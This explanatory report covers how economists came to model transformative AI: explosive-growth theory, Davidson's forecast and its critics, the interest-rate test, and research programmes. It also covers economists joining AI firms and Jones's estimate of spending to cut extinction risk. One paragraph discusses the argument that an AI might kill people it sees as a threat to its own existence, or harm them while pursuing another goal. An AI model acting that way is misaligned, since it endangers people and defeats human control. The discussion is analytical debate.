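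An explosion doesn't always require machines to do everything. Aghion and colleagues show that when the elasticity of substitution is exactly one, both in production and in research, output reaches infinity at a finite date if

σ/(1 − α) × β/(1 − φ) > 1.

Here α and β are the automated shares of production and research, and σ measures how strongly ideas raise output. If machines do half of each kind of work and φ is also one half, the condition holds whenever σ is above one half.

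The condition holds, but its original proof contained a mistake. In an annotated copy of the chapter, Charles Jones marks the last step as wrong, thanks Philip Trammell for a correct proof, and links to an "elegant" one by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.

Under this condition, if machines did all research and the ratio were one third, as in the lower estimate above, they would also need to do more than two thirds of production to set off an explosion. With a ratio of three fifths, 40% would be enough. Economists usually measure α by capital's share of income, which in the United States is already between a third and a half, depending on the method. With the higher ratio, automating research might therefore be enough without any further automation of production.

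That conclusion holds only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is exactly one. Trammell and Korinek read the evidence as putting it at one or below. If it is below one, the tasks that still need humans limit production, and the conclusion fails.

Aghion and colleagues also considered an AI that rapidly improves its own intelligence, a scenario familiar from futurist writing. They divided work into cognitive and physical tasks and assumed that production needs both. In their model, even unlimited intelligence raises output only modestly if it improves only the cognitive tasks. Output explodes if the AI can also find ways to make physical work vastly more productive, but natural laws may prevent that. Computers have become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, while power stations have improved only modestly and thermodynamics limits their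 efficiency.

### Which assumptions lead to which kind of growth

By 2023 there were enough models of this sort for Trammell and Korinek to compare them in a common framework. In the first version of their survey, they concluded that sufficiently advanced AI would probably let capital both replicate and improve itself. In the revised version, they separated the two more sharply, finding that automating production would raise growth dramatically under almost any standard assumptions, whereas automating research alone might not.

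| What machines can do | Further assumption | Result for growth |
|---|---|---|
| All production | Technology improves at a constant rate | Growth rate rises without limit |
| All production | Natural resources keep a fixed share of income | Constant growth, much faster than today |
| All research | Ideas quickly get harder to find | Faster growth, but only if population grows |
| All research | Ideas get harder to find only slowly | Output reaches infinity at a finite date |
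| All research | Extra researchers soon stop adding anything | Faster growth, up to a ceiling |
| All research | Rapid innovation destroys innovators' profits | Growth may rise or fall |
| All production and all research | Progress depends on research effort | Output reaches infinity at a finite date in most cases |

According to the survey, natural resources limit growth less than one might expect. Their owners receive less than 5% of income. If that share stays at 5% and machines do everything else, technical progress of 1% a year produces growth of about 20% a year, compared with 1.5% when capital's share is one third. Humanity also uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth. Resources could eventually become a tighter limit if nothing can replace them and the technology for using them improves too slowly. Even then, if both production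 and research were automated soon, growth would first accelerate for a substantial period.

The limits on research are harder to dismiss. Some experiments have to follow one another, so a million extra researchers may not finish a project any sooner. Competition can also weaken the incentive to innovate. A firm that spends $1 billion on a new product may recover the money if it leads the market for ten years, but not if a rival uses AI to overtake it after ten days. Aghion and colleagues built a model in which growth falls when AI speeds up one stage of innovation, because people no longer find it worthwhile to invest in the other stage.

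Economists also disagree about the underlying theory of research. In the "semi-endogenous" theory associated with Charles Jones, progress is slow mainly because researchers are scarce, so machines that do research speed up progress. Other theories explain steady growth by the limits just described, in which case more researchers may add little. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cautions that writers on AI risk have relied too heavily on the semi-endogenous theory. The post attributes this partly to the coincidence that the theory's main proponent is also interested in AI.

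### From possibility to forecast

The models use the same equations for saving, investment and research that economists apply to ordinary growth, and they produce accelerating growth once machines can replace people closely enough. Before 2017 an economist could reasonably suspect that the idea of explosive growth rested on a confusion, but a critic now has to say which of the models' assumptions is false. Charles Jones himself, for example, doubts that full automation will come quickly. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he argues that growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains.

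None of the models includes a date for full automation. Trammell and Korinek argue that it will probably come eventually, even if machines never get cheaper, because rising wages would make expensive robots worth buying. Suppose a robot that can do any job costs twenty times as much per year as a worker. If wages rise by 2% a year and the robot's cost doesn't change, it becomes competitive after about 150 years. If engineers cut its cost by 95%, it is competitive at once. Economic theory is little help in judging which case is closer to the truth. Later scenarios by Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues run to 2030, but they assume the pace of AI progress.

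Economic data may not show in advance whether growth will accelerate, either. Trammell and Korinek write that updating Nordhaus's tests to 2025 doesn't change his conclusions, but that the tests could miss an acceleration that starts with automated research.

Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, shows that measured growth can slow while an economy's capacity to produce accelerates, so the statistics might look normal even then. GDP growth is the average growth rate of individual goods, weighted by spending on each. If goods whose supply grows by 30% a year take 90% of spending, they add 27 percentage points to growth. Suppose people then move most of their spending to a new product whose supply grows by only 1% a year, leaving the fast-growing goods with 10%. Measured growth falls to about 4%, although the supply of those goods still grows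 by 30% a year.

Forecasting with these models requires estimating how likely each assumption is to hold, and by when. Growth theorists mostly left that to others, and Davidson attempted it in 2021.

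## Which economists brought the question into the profession, and how?

Davidson took up the question because Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the foundation where he worked, wanted to know how much priority to give to risks from AI in its spending. His colleague Ajeya Cotra had drafted a forecast that gave about a 50% chance by 2050, and about 80% by 2100, of AI that would raise world growth to 20–30% a year. Davidson asked whether economics gave good reason to dismiss figures that high, and in June 2021 he concluded that it did not. His report is best known for putting the chance of explosive growth this century above 10%, but its outline of the appendices gives about 30%, so the lower figure is better read as a minimum.

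Experts on long-run growth did not expect explosive growth. In the most comprehensive survey Davidson could find, their average estimate for growth in world income per person up to 2100 was 2.1% a year, and all thought it 90% likely that growth would average less than 5%. However, the survey gave respondents growth rates only for the twentieth century and included no questions about explosive growth or AI. Davidson therefore sought comments from economists, including Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. Korinek and Trammell reviewed drafts in depth.

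### Is there a precedent for 30% growth?

Davidson based his historical argument on the fact that growth has sped up before. World growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, then only a few hundred to reach 3%. He explained this with a feedback loop in which new ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke around 1880, when richer families began having fewer children. AI could restore it, because an economy can turn output into more AI systems much as it once turned food into more people.

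Benjamin Jones's *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"* praised the balance of Davidson's report but called 30% growth "very unlikely". Jones knew the idea well, having helped to build the models in which full automation makes growth explode. Among other things, he doubted the way Davidson measured past accelerations in growth.

| Change in world growth per year | As a ratio | In percentage points |
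|---|---|---|
| 0.03% to 0.3% | 10 times | 0.27 |
| 0.3% to 3% | 10 times | 2.7 |
| 3% to 30% | 10 times | 27 |

The next jump in the growth rate looks like the previous two when measured as a ratio, but in percentage points it is ten times larger than anything on record. Jones preferred percentage points because the ratio depends on ancient growth rates that nobody knows well. If growth was once zero, it has already risen by an infinite ratio, and by that reasoning any future rate would be possible.

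Davidson agreed that this weakened his argument. He suggested counting only growth rates that societies had kept up while world output doubled several times, which excludes rates close to zero. He also imagined an economist in 1600 using Jones's reasoning to rule out 3% growth, which would have been a mistake. The example is a good answer to anyone who dismisses 30% growth out of hand. But it can't show that ratios are the right measure, because Davidson chose a period in which they happened to give the right answer.

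Jones also noted that growth of 30% a year would raise income per person roughly a thousandfold in 25 years (about 700-fold by exact calculation). Income per person in the United States is now about 100 times what a person needs to survive, so, Jones wrote, those 25 years would have to produce ten times all the gains of human history.

That comparison overstates the difficulty. Measured in doublings, a hundredfold gain takes nearly seven and a thousandfold gain takes ten, so the 25 years would need about one and a half times the progress of all earlier history. Davidson instead argued that much early progress had gone into supporting more people rather than making each one richer, and Jones accepted this. Jones added that 30% growth for a limited period, such as a decade, seemed more plausible than a century of it, which would make people 250 billion times richer. Davidson agreed that long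 periods were less likely. His definition of explosive growth doesn't say how long it must last, so the two were closer on this point than they first appeared.

### Could an economy change that fast?

Jones's other objections were more practical. He argued that doubling productivity every two and a half years would mean constantly replacing equipment. The move from horses to aircraft left the world with many airports and few stables, and he expected a thousandfold gain to require an even bigger change in far less time.

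Davidson replied that some large gains would need little new infrastructure. AI systems could provide as much medical advice, teaching and therapy as people wanted, or guide a plumber through a difficult repair. He also pointed out that some people already consume more than $1 million worth of goods and services a year, while the world average income is about $10,000. Bringing everyone up to that level within 18 years would mean growth of about 30% a year and would not require a new kind of aircraft.

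The second suggestion is hard to accept as he put it. People who spend $1 million a year spend much of it on large houses, travel and other people's time, and supplying eight billion people with those would take an enormous amount of construction. Jones's objection was that most countries already fail to use existing technology, often because of corruption, conflict or insecure property rights. He saw no argument that AI would solve these problems. Davidson answered that poor countries also lack skilled labour, which AI could supply. As evidence, he said that skilled migrants to poor countries don't earn much less than they would in rich ones.

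Jones also worried about political resistance. Airlines and pilots would try to block whatever made aircraft obsolete, doctors and lawyers would defend their professions, and governments would hesitate to dismiss unionised staff. Davidson accepted that such resistance could significantly delay explosive growth but thought it couldn't stop it permanently, because a single region that allowed full automation would outgrow the others. A region with 1% of world output that sustained growth of 30% a year would overtake the rest of the world combined in about 20 years if the rest grew by 3%. But it would need chips, energy and raw materials from countries that might refuse to sell them.

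Bottlenecks were Jones's main reason for doubt, and he has since made them central to his research.

### Korinek's review

Korinek was more sympathetic. In *Comments on GWP Growth*, he agreed that economists should take seriously the possibility that growth will accelerate over periods that matter to people, though not for ever. He thought the report's most important contribution might be getting readers to consider the question at all.

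Korinek was nevertheless sceptical of extrapolating from history. Organisms stayed microscopic for billions of years, and then animals grew up to the size of dinosaurs. Anyone who had extended that trend would have predicted animals tall enough to reach the moon. He gave some weight to steady growth continuing, some to acceleration, and significant weight to neither pattern holding.

Korinek's main theoretical suggestion was about what would make growth accelerate. Davidson's draft had concentrated on whether the supply of labour could grow with output. Korinek thought the more general question was whether the economy had increasing returns to all the inputs that people can accumulate, and Davidson revised the report to reflect this. Korinek also saw no clear sign in the data that technology was gradually becoming a better substitute for labour, so economists couldn't use past growth to predict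 when transformative AI would arrive. He also questioned whether an AI take-off would show up in GDP at all, since GDP counts only what people consume or invest.

### Economists who already had standing

Korinek came to the subject from conventional macroeconomics. According to *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole, 2026), he spent his early career on financial crises and turned to AI in 2015, when the technology was improving quickly and he had just become a father. Before he joined the University of Virginia in 2018, he warned his future colleagues about the change in his research, and they supported it.

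Korinek's work with Joseph Stiglitz, who won the Nobel Prize in 2001, connected transformative AI to an old concern of economics, the distribution of income. Korinek's research summary describes three of their papers. One discusses how societies could distribute income that doesn't come from wages. Another develops a framework for steering innovation towards technologies that raise the demand for labour. The third argues that governments can compensate their own citizens for losses but have no effective way to compensate whole countries that AI makes poorer.

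Korinek was also part of the AI governance research community. JVI's 2024 biography, *Anton Korinek*, lists him as an NBER affiliate and as the economics lead at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation founded in Oxford. The Richmond Fed notes in an interview that he helped edit *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* and testified before the US Senate. He was one of a handful of experts who wrote a report for the G7 governments, according to UVA Today's *How Will AI Fundamentally Transform Our Economy?* (2025). Few others were trusted by academic economists, AI governance researchers and governments at the same time.

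His own expectations have risen. In Clearer Thinking's *What impact will AI have on jobs and the economy?* (2026), he recalled predicting in 2023 that AI would add 1.5 percentage points a year to growth for a decade. He now thought AI systems were "probably pretty close" to being able to improve themselves. By September 2026 he was telling Cole that full automation of AI research, if it happened, might bring a growth explosion in as little as three years. He also said that AI was not yet visible in the big macroeconomic figures.

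Erik Brynjolfsson had studied computers and productivity for longer and had a wider audience in business. In *The Second Machine Age* (2014), he and Andrew McAfee predicted large economic effects from digital technology well before most economists did. To explain why these effects had not appeared in the statistics, he argued in 2017 that economic effects can lag decades behind the most advanced technology. This argument, which Davidson cites, allowed economists to take AI seriously without claiming that it had already raised growth.

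Brynjolfsson directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which measures AI's current effects and studies what it might do later. In August 2026 the lab published new figures showing that employment among young workers in jobs exposed to AI had fallen 19% behind that of their peers. Empirical economists can check a result like that whatever they think of explosive growth. The lab has also given younger researchers on transformative AI, including Trammell and Basil Halperin, a base inside a leading university.

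Ajay Agrawal, who studies innovation and entrepreneurship, contributed mainly by bringing people together. He established the economics of AI as a subject at the NBER with the 2017 conference, which drew the attention of economists who had come for other subjects to full automation. He later wrote the research agenda on transformative AI with Brynjolfsson and Korinek.

Charles (Chad) Jones made transformative AI a respectable subject among growth theorists. He took his doctorate at MIT in 1993 and taught at Stanford and Berkeley, according to Stanford GSB's *Charles I. Jones*. He has also been a co-editor of *Econometrica*, one of the most selective journals in economics. Economists already widely used his theory of growth when he helped apply it to AI, so even sceptics who rejected his assumptions about automation could hardly say that he didn't understand growth. He has also studied the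 risk that AI could be catastrophic for humanity, which economists had largely left to others.

### Arrivals from effective altruism and technology companies

Philip Trammell came to the question through effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Many of its members consider AI a serious threat to humanity. While completing his doctorate at Oxford, he was affiliated with the Global Priorities Institute, a university research centre with close ties to the movement. The institute first released his survey with Korinek as a working paper in 2020. The survey showed researchers concerned about AI risk which of their claims followed from standard growth theory and which needed extra assumptions. It also collected scattered models in a form economists could teach and criticise.

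Trammell still works in both communities. Epoch AI's profile, *Phil Trammell*, lists him as a senior researcher there and a research scholar at Brynjolfsson's lab. In July 2026 he examined whether millions of automated researchers could divide their work well enough to cause an intelligence explosion. A month later, he and three colleagues estimated that official statistics miss most of the income that the chip designer Nvidia generates in the US, and had therefore understated US growth by about 0.3 percentage points.

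Basil Halperin trained conventionally, with a doctorate from MIT, and is now an assistant professor at Virginia who also works on monetary policy, according to the University of Virginia's page *Basil Halperin*. But his best-known work on AI, written with Trevor Chow and Zachary Mazlish, first reached a wide audience on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2023. It uses interest rates to test whether investors expect transformative AI.

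The reasoning comes from a textbook formula:

real interest rate = impatience + θ × expected growth of consumption,

where θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save, so lenders must offer them more. If impatience is 1% and θ is one, expected growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%, and expected growth of 30% gives 31%. People who expect AI to kill them also have little reason to save, and an annual extinction risk of 5% would add roughly five points. Either expectation should therefore push real rates far above their usual level. If rates stay low, investors probably don't expect explosive growth or extinction soon, although they may simply be wrong.

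Macroeconomists could engage with this argument without first forming a view about the technology. It also interested people concerned with AI risk, and Halperin discussed it on the podcast of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on dangers from AI. In 2025 he also helped to recruit others by announcing a fellowship in the economics of AI.

Tom Cunningham came to the question through technology companies. He earned a doctorate at the London School of Economics, was an assistant professor in Stockholm, and worked at Facebook, Twitter and OpenAI, according to METR's *Tom Cunningham*. He is now at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, where he works on evaluation methods and models of AI that improves itself.

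In *Taking AGI Literally*, a 2026 draft essay, Cunningham writes that its ideas will seem obviously wrong to his economist friends and obviously right to his AI friends. At OpenAI he used to argue that the modest demand for online freelancers showed that artificial workers wouldn't be worth very much. He changed his mind partly because many highly paid people already do their jobs over the internet.

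In the essay, he assumes that AI can do everything a person can do, including physical work through robots, and that the effective workforce doubles every year. If labour earns two thirds of income, a standard production function implies that output rises by about 59% in the first year, even with no new machines or buildings. (Cunningham's draft gives a third, which is too low.) Slow adoption wouldn't prevent the acceleration for long. He calculates that even if firms closed only 3.5% of the gap between actual and potential output each year, output would more than double in about five years, because the potential would keep doubling. The calculation depends on his assumption that AI workers fully replace human ones, and economists who expect modest growth mostly doubt that this will happen soon.

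### The move into AI companies

Technology companies were hiring economists long before they worried about transformative AI. Athey and Luca (2018) found in *Economists (and Economics) in Tech Companies* that hundreds of economists with doctorates had joined the industry within five years. These economists worked on problems like pricing and online market design. The newer recruits study how their employers' products may affect the rest of society, and they publish much of that work for governments and the public.

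In June 2025 Korinek was one of ten economic thinkers on Anthropic's new Economic Advisory Council (Hendrick, 2025, *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI's Economic Impact on New Council*). In 2026 he joined the company's staff while on leave from the University of Virginia, and by September he was leading its research on transformative AI. He remained a co-director of the university's initiative on the subject.

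Tiku (2026) reports in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* that Chad Jones also joined Anthropic in 2026 and that Alex Imas of the University of Chicago went to Google. Both are on leave from their universities. Ronnie Chatterji, on leave from Duke University, is OpenAI's chief economist, and Peter McCrory is Anthropic's. OpenAI also employs academics part-time as "Economists in Residence". In *Meet the world's top AI-pilled economists* (2026), The Economist found most academic economists "oddly uninterested" in AI's effects and thought the field's centre of gravity was moving away from universities.

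The companies offer computing power, better pay, sometimes shares, and data that outsiders can't get. They may also offer some influence over the technology. McCrory said his team was testing whether Anthropic could steer its AI towards helping workers instead of replacing them, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026). Korinek and Stiglitz had proposed something close to this in theory, but an economist outside the company could not try it. McCrory admitted he didn't know whether such steering was possible.

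### Access to data and conflicts of interest

AI companies' data are of limited use for predicting job losses. Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research for a time and left in May 2026, told Tiku that records of how people use ChatGPT don't show whether an AI agent is about to replace a worker. Employers' records are often better for that purpose, and academics can sometimes get them, as Brynjolfsson's lab did when it used data from the payroll company ADP to study young workers. AI companies have a clearer advantage in knowing what unreleased systems can do and how much of their own research AI has already taken over. These facts matter most for a model of automated research and are the hardest for outsiders to check.

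The best-documented complaint about independence concerns OpenAI. When Cunningham left in September 2025, he wrote in a farewell message that the team was torn between serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. Four anonymous sources told *WIRED* that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms, and that this contributed to at least two departures. OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope, as quoted in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*.

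Other evidence is weaker. Brad Carson, a former university president, told Tiku that former academics had sent him policy papers that their new employers in the technology industry would not let them publish. He didn't name the companies, and he chairs a political fund that Anthropic and employees of leading AI firms support. Stephen Casper of Harvard said that researchers who hope for a job at an AI company may avoid certain topics years before they apply, and that no disclosure rule would reveal this.

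A company may want to play down job losses when it speaks to politicians, but it may also want to impress investors with the power of its technology. Its forecast of very high growth is therefore not necessarily an admission against its own interests, even if the forecast includes high unemployment.

Readers can protect themselves best when a study states all its assumptions. Anthropic lets anyone change the assumptions behind the scenarios by Korinek, Jones and colleagues. In *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, Tabarrok (2026), an economist outside the company, praised that openness and pointed out a result that is easy to miss in the headline figures. In the extreme scenario, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, but output is 32% higher than it would be without AI. Since 0.45 × 1.32 is about 0.60, workers as a group earn almost exactly as much as they would have without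 AI. Anyone can check that multiplication without Anthropic's data. Outsiders can do much less with a study based on private records, and nothing with one that a company decides not to release.

Open Philanthropy had already made AI risk a priority when Davidson wrote his report, so a finding that economics ruled out explosive growth would have been awkward for the foundation. But it had critics review the report, and their objections are public.

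These economists have kept their influence in government while working for AI companies. In July 2026 Chad Jones became a co-leader of a Federal Reserve task force on productivity and jobs, and Anthropic told Tiku that Jones serves as an independent expert. The other leaders are Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, and Asha Sharma, a Microsoft executive, according to SIEPR's *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force*. All three work for companies with a financial stake in the technology whose effects they will assess.

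## What did the conferences and research programmes of 2024 and 2025 do?

Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal did much of the organising behind the research agenda, meetings and book that economists devoted to transformative AI. They also found a way for economists to contribute without first deciding whether such AI was likely.

### From Asilomar to a research agenda

In March 2024, a workshop on the economics of transformative AI took place at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. That November, Brynjolfsson and colleagues wrote a draft research agenda with funding from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, and thanked the workshop's participants in it. Halperin and Trammell were their research assistants.

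The draft justified its urgency partly with forecasts from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions. In 2020 the median forecast for when an AI system could outperform most people at a broad set of cognitive and physical tasks was 2062. By 2022 it was 2042, and by late 2024 it was 2032. Such forecasts may be badly wrong, but if they were even roughly right, economists who waited for the technology to arrive would start too late to help.

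In 2025 Brynjolfsson and colleagues released the agenda as an NBER working paper organised around nine "Grand Challenges". A year later they published it in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists.

| Challenge | Example of what economists would study |
|---|---|
| Economic growth | Which inputs would hold growth back |
| Innovation | How much faster discovery would become |
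| Income distribution | What would happen to wages, jobs and inequality |
| Decision-making power | Whether a few companies or countries would gain control |
| Geoeconomics | How trade and relations between countries would change |
| Information flows | Whether AI would spread truth or misinformation |
| Safety risks | How to weigh economic gains against dangers, including extinction |
| Human well-being | How people would find meaning if nobody needed their work |
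| Transition dynamics | How all these changes would unfold over time |

Growth theorists had concentrated on the first two challenges. The longer list gave specialists in labour, trade and competition a reason to take part, because it included many questions they already studied.

The agenda also proposed indicators that economists could track, including AI's use of energy and computing power, interest rates, share prices and labour's share of income. Finding a threshold that marks the arrival of transformative AI is harder. A popular candidate is AI that can do 80% of human tasks, but the draft points out that machines have probably already taken over more than 80% of the tasks people did in 1800. People have since moved on to other tasks, so whether the threshold has been met depends on which period's tasks one counts. Karnofsky had avoided this problem by tying his test to the jobs of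 2016.

Korinek built up the subject at the University of Virginia. In January 2025 he told UVA Today about a conference he had just organised in San Francisco that included leading AI companies. The Future of Life Institute's *University of Virginia* (2025) records a grant of $109,564 for his research. In August 2025 he launched the university's Economics of Transformative AI Initiative (EconTAI). The University of Virginia's *UVA Economics Professor Named to TIME's List of Most Influential People* calls it the first research centre dedicated to the subject.

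Stanford soon offered a course called *The Economics of Transformative AI*. Its syllabus starts with a review of economics, then covers inequality, existential risk, AI governance and longtermism, the view that the effects of present choices on the far future matter greatly. Most of these topics would have been unusual in an economics course ten years earlier.

### Assuming a country of geniuses

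The Windfall Trust, an organisation concerned with sharing the gains from AI, and the NBER each ran a workshop in September 2025. The NBER held its workshop at Stanford on 18 and 19 September and says that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Microsoft paid for it. Authors there had 20 minutes to present a paper, a critic had ten to respond, and the audience had 20 for questions.

Brynjolfsson opened the Stanford workshop by repeating the contributors' assignment, which Agrawal and colleagues quote in their introduction to the resulting volume. Contributors were to assume that AI had become a "country of geniuses in a data center" and each work out what this would mean for their own specialism. The phrase comes from a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and means millions of AI systems that match or surpass the brightest people in virtually every intellectual field and work 10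 to 100 times faster.

This made it much easier to take part. A tax expert with no special knowledge of when AI will match human thinking can still say what would happen to tax revenue if wages collapsed, but might reasonably refuse to write a paper that depended on a forecast. Economists often reason from assumptions like this, for example when they ask what a tariff would do before anyone has proposed one. The assignment also kept the discussion from returning to whether the technology would ever exist.

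Joseph Stiglitz's chapter with Màxim Ventura-Bolet shows how the method worked. In 1980 Stiglitz and Sanford Grossman had shown that if market prices revealed everything investors knew, nobody would pay to gather information. The new chapter applies similar reasoning to AI. If a newspaper spends $50,000 on an investigation and AI systems immediately give everyone the findings for free, the newspaper can't earn its money back. It stops investigating, and the AI systems eventually have less reliable information to pass on.

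Authors had to accept the assumption, so their presence is weak evidence of what they expected. The participants also disagreed about the dangers. Joshua Gans, who had co-organised the 2017 conference and co-wrote the new volume's first chapter, recalled that quite a few people there saw a good chance that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. In *I think we will be ok*, he wrote that these people were more likely to come from Silicon Valley.

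Gans disagreed with an argument he had heard, that AI would kill people because it saw them as a threat to its existence. He replied that people would not threaten something so valuable to them, so the AI would have no need to defend itself. His reply does not cover the possibility that an AI might harm people as a side effect of pursuing some other goal, or because a person told it to. Gans does take that last danger seriously and expects it to come first.

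The assignment didn't require anyone to estimate how likely the assumption was, so governments can't tell from the papers how much to prepare. The papers also differ in how capable they assume AI to be. A country of geniuses in a data centre could do intellectual work but would still need people or robots to lay bricks, while Pascual Restrepo's chapter considers AI that can do all valuable work.

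### The volume and its gaps

The volume that Brynjolfsson and colleagues edited has sixteen chapters in five parts, and a comment by other economists follows each chapter.

| Part | Chapters | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations of transformative AI economics | 3 | The value of abundant genius, AI in research, economic statistics |
| Markets, competition and organisation | 4 | Market power, AI agents as buyers and sellers, the future of firms |
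| Labour, distribution and human welfare | 4 | Workers' ability to adapt, wages, meaning, help with personal decisions |
| Information, knowledge and systemic risks | 3 | Central planning, scientific methods, the quality of information |
| Policy responses and long-term considerations | 2 | Taxation, spending on existential risk |

In the first chapter, Agrawal, Gans and Avi Goldfarb find that a sudden supply of genius would at first be worth less than one might expect, because most firms have organised their work to avoid problems that only a genius could solve. An insurer, for example, may refuse to cover unusual risks because its staff can't price them. An AI that can price them adds little until the insurer decides to sell that cover.

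Publication was fast by the standards of economics. Journals can take years to review a paper, so the NBER put chapters online while it prepared the book. "There is some urgency to get things out," Korinek said, according to *Future-proofing*, a *New York Times* column reprinted by DT Next. Because the chapters came out so quickly, readers have to rely more on the published comments to find their weaknesses.

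The volume develops geoeconomics less than the agenda's other challenges. One chapter considers countries that import AI from foreign monopolies, but none is mainly about rivalry between states. A second collection filled part of that gap in December 2025, when the Stanford Digital Economy Lab published volume 2 of *The Digitalist Papers*, 21 essays on transformative AI for a general audience. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI and the Project Liberty Institute supported the collection. Two of the essays deal with competition between the United States and China, according to the Project Liberty Institute's *Stanford Digital Economy Lab Releases "The Digitalist Papers, Volume 2"* (2025).

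The essays could also recommend policies, which the NBER doesn't allow in its publications. Nicolas Berggruen and Nathan Gardels, for instance, proposed giving everyone an ownership stake in AI. Other contributors included OpenAI's chief financial officer, a former head of Google and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. But at least five of the NBER volume's chapters share authors with essays in this collection, so the number of events and publications makes the field look larger than it was.

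There were fewer forecasts of AI's economic effects than models of them. In notes posted on his website in October 2025, Cunningham (2025) observed that many people had published forecasts of AI's capabilities, but far fewer had forecast its effects on GDP, consumption, employment, wages or asset prices. The most explicit economic forecast he knew of that allowed for very capable AI came from GATE, a model by Epoch AI. He also wanted better measures of what AI systems can do and more theory about why they improve.

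Part of the difficulty was that economists had neither an agreed definition of transformative AI nor a standard model to forecast with.

### How much is it worth spending to prevent extinction?

The volume's last chapter, Chad Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), applies an ordinary tool of government to human extinction. Jones admitted that the question had first struck him as too open-ended for standard economics. He considered two ways AI might kill everyone. Someone could use it to design a terrible virus, or a superintelligent AI could itself prove lethal.

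Jones started from the value of a statistical life, which American agencies put at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The figure measures how people trade money against small risks of death. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

By the same reasoning, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than America's annual GDP per person, about $85,000. If the danger is 10 to 20 years away, people could spread the payment over that time, spending roughly 5–10% of their income each year.

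This calculation assumes that the money would remove the whole risk. To allow for spending that works less well, Jones derived a rule for the best share of income to spend, s:

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, so $10 million is about 180 years at $56,000 a year. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%. This is the rough basis for the claim that spending more than 1% of GDP could be justified.

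Jones then built a fuller model. In its baseline, the risk is 1% and arrives once, after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter. The optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

He also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, and it was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs. In a third of them it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did too little to reduce it. These figures all exclude future generations, and adding one as large as today's population raises the baseline to 29.5%.

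The baseline of spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years looks far too high given Jones's own value of life. It would cost about $134,000 per person at today's income and lower the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The March 2025 draft seems to mix units, with spending measured against ten years of income but the value of a life against one year. The simulations use the same model, so their average is probably too high as well.

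With consistent units, the baseline assumptions would justify no spending. The first 1% of a year's GDP would cost about $850 per person and buy only about $345 worth of safety.

That case against spending assumes a low baseline risk. If the other assumptions stay the same, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.5%. In the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

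Jones's assumption about effectiveness matters just as much, and there is hardly any evidence for it. In the baseline, spending even a year's GDP, about $30 trillion, would remove only a quarter of the total risk. The first few billion dollars might reduce the risk by much more per dollar. If $30 billion cut the risk from 1% to 0.99%, it would cost each American less than $100 and be worth $1,000 to them. *The New York Times* put worldwide spending on existential risk from AI at a little over $100 million in 2024. Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right number was "way bigger than anything we're spending now", which is much easier to defend than any particular share of GDP.

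In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, questioned the paper's risk figures because they come from surveys, in which people often handle small probabilities badly. He also doubted the model's assumption that safety spending is separate from AI development, since most proposals for reducing the risk would affect how companies build AI. If safety mainly means building AI more slowly, one drawback is that people would have to wait longer for the medicines and income it would bring.

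Jones had examined that trade-off in an earlier paper, asking how large a one-time risk of extinction people should accept for AI that raised growth to 10% a year. If AI also helped people live longer, fairly large risks could be worth taking. Valuing lives in the usual way can therefore favour going ahead with AI as well as spending heavily on safety.

Judith Chevalier of Yale, who wrote the volume's comment on the chapter, accepted its main message but doubted that governments would act on it. In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) compared AI with asteroids, which could also kill everyone. She estimated that the United States had spent about $3 billion on asteroid defence and reduced the chance of a fatal strike over ten years by about 12 in a million. For a population of 340 million, those figures imply a value of only about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the figure Jones used.

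Her estimate overstates the benefit of asteroid defence, because it assumes that a city-destroying asteroid striking anywhere in the United States would kill everyone in the country. Counting only asteroids that could end civilisation would raise the implied value to about $1.2 million, still far below the official value. Public opposition doesn't explain the gap, since only 9% of Americans in a 2023 poll thought NASA shouldn't work on asteroid defence.

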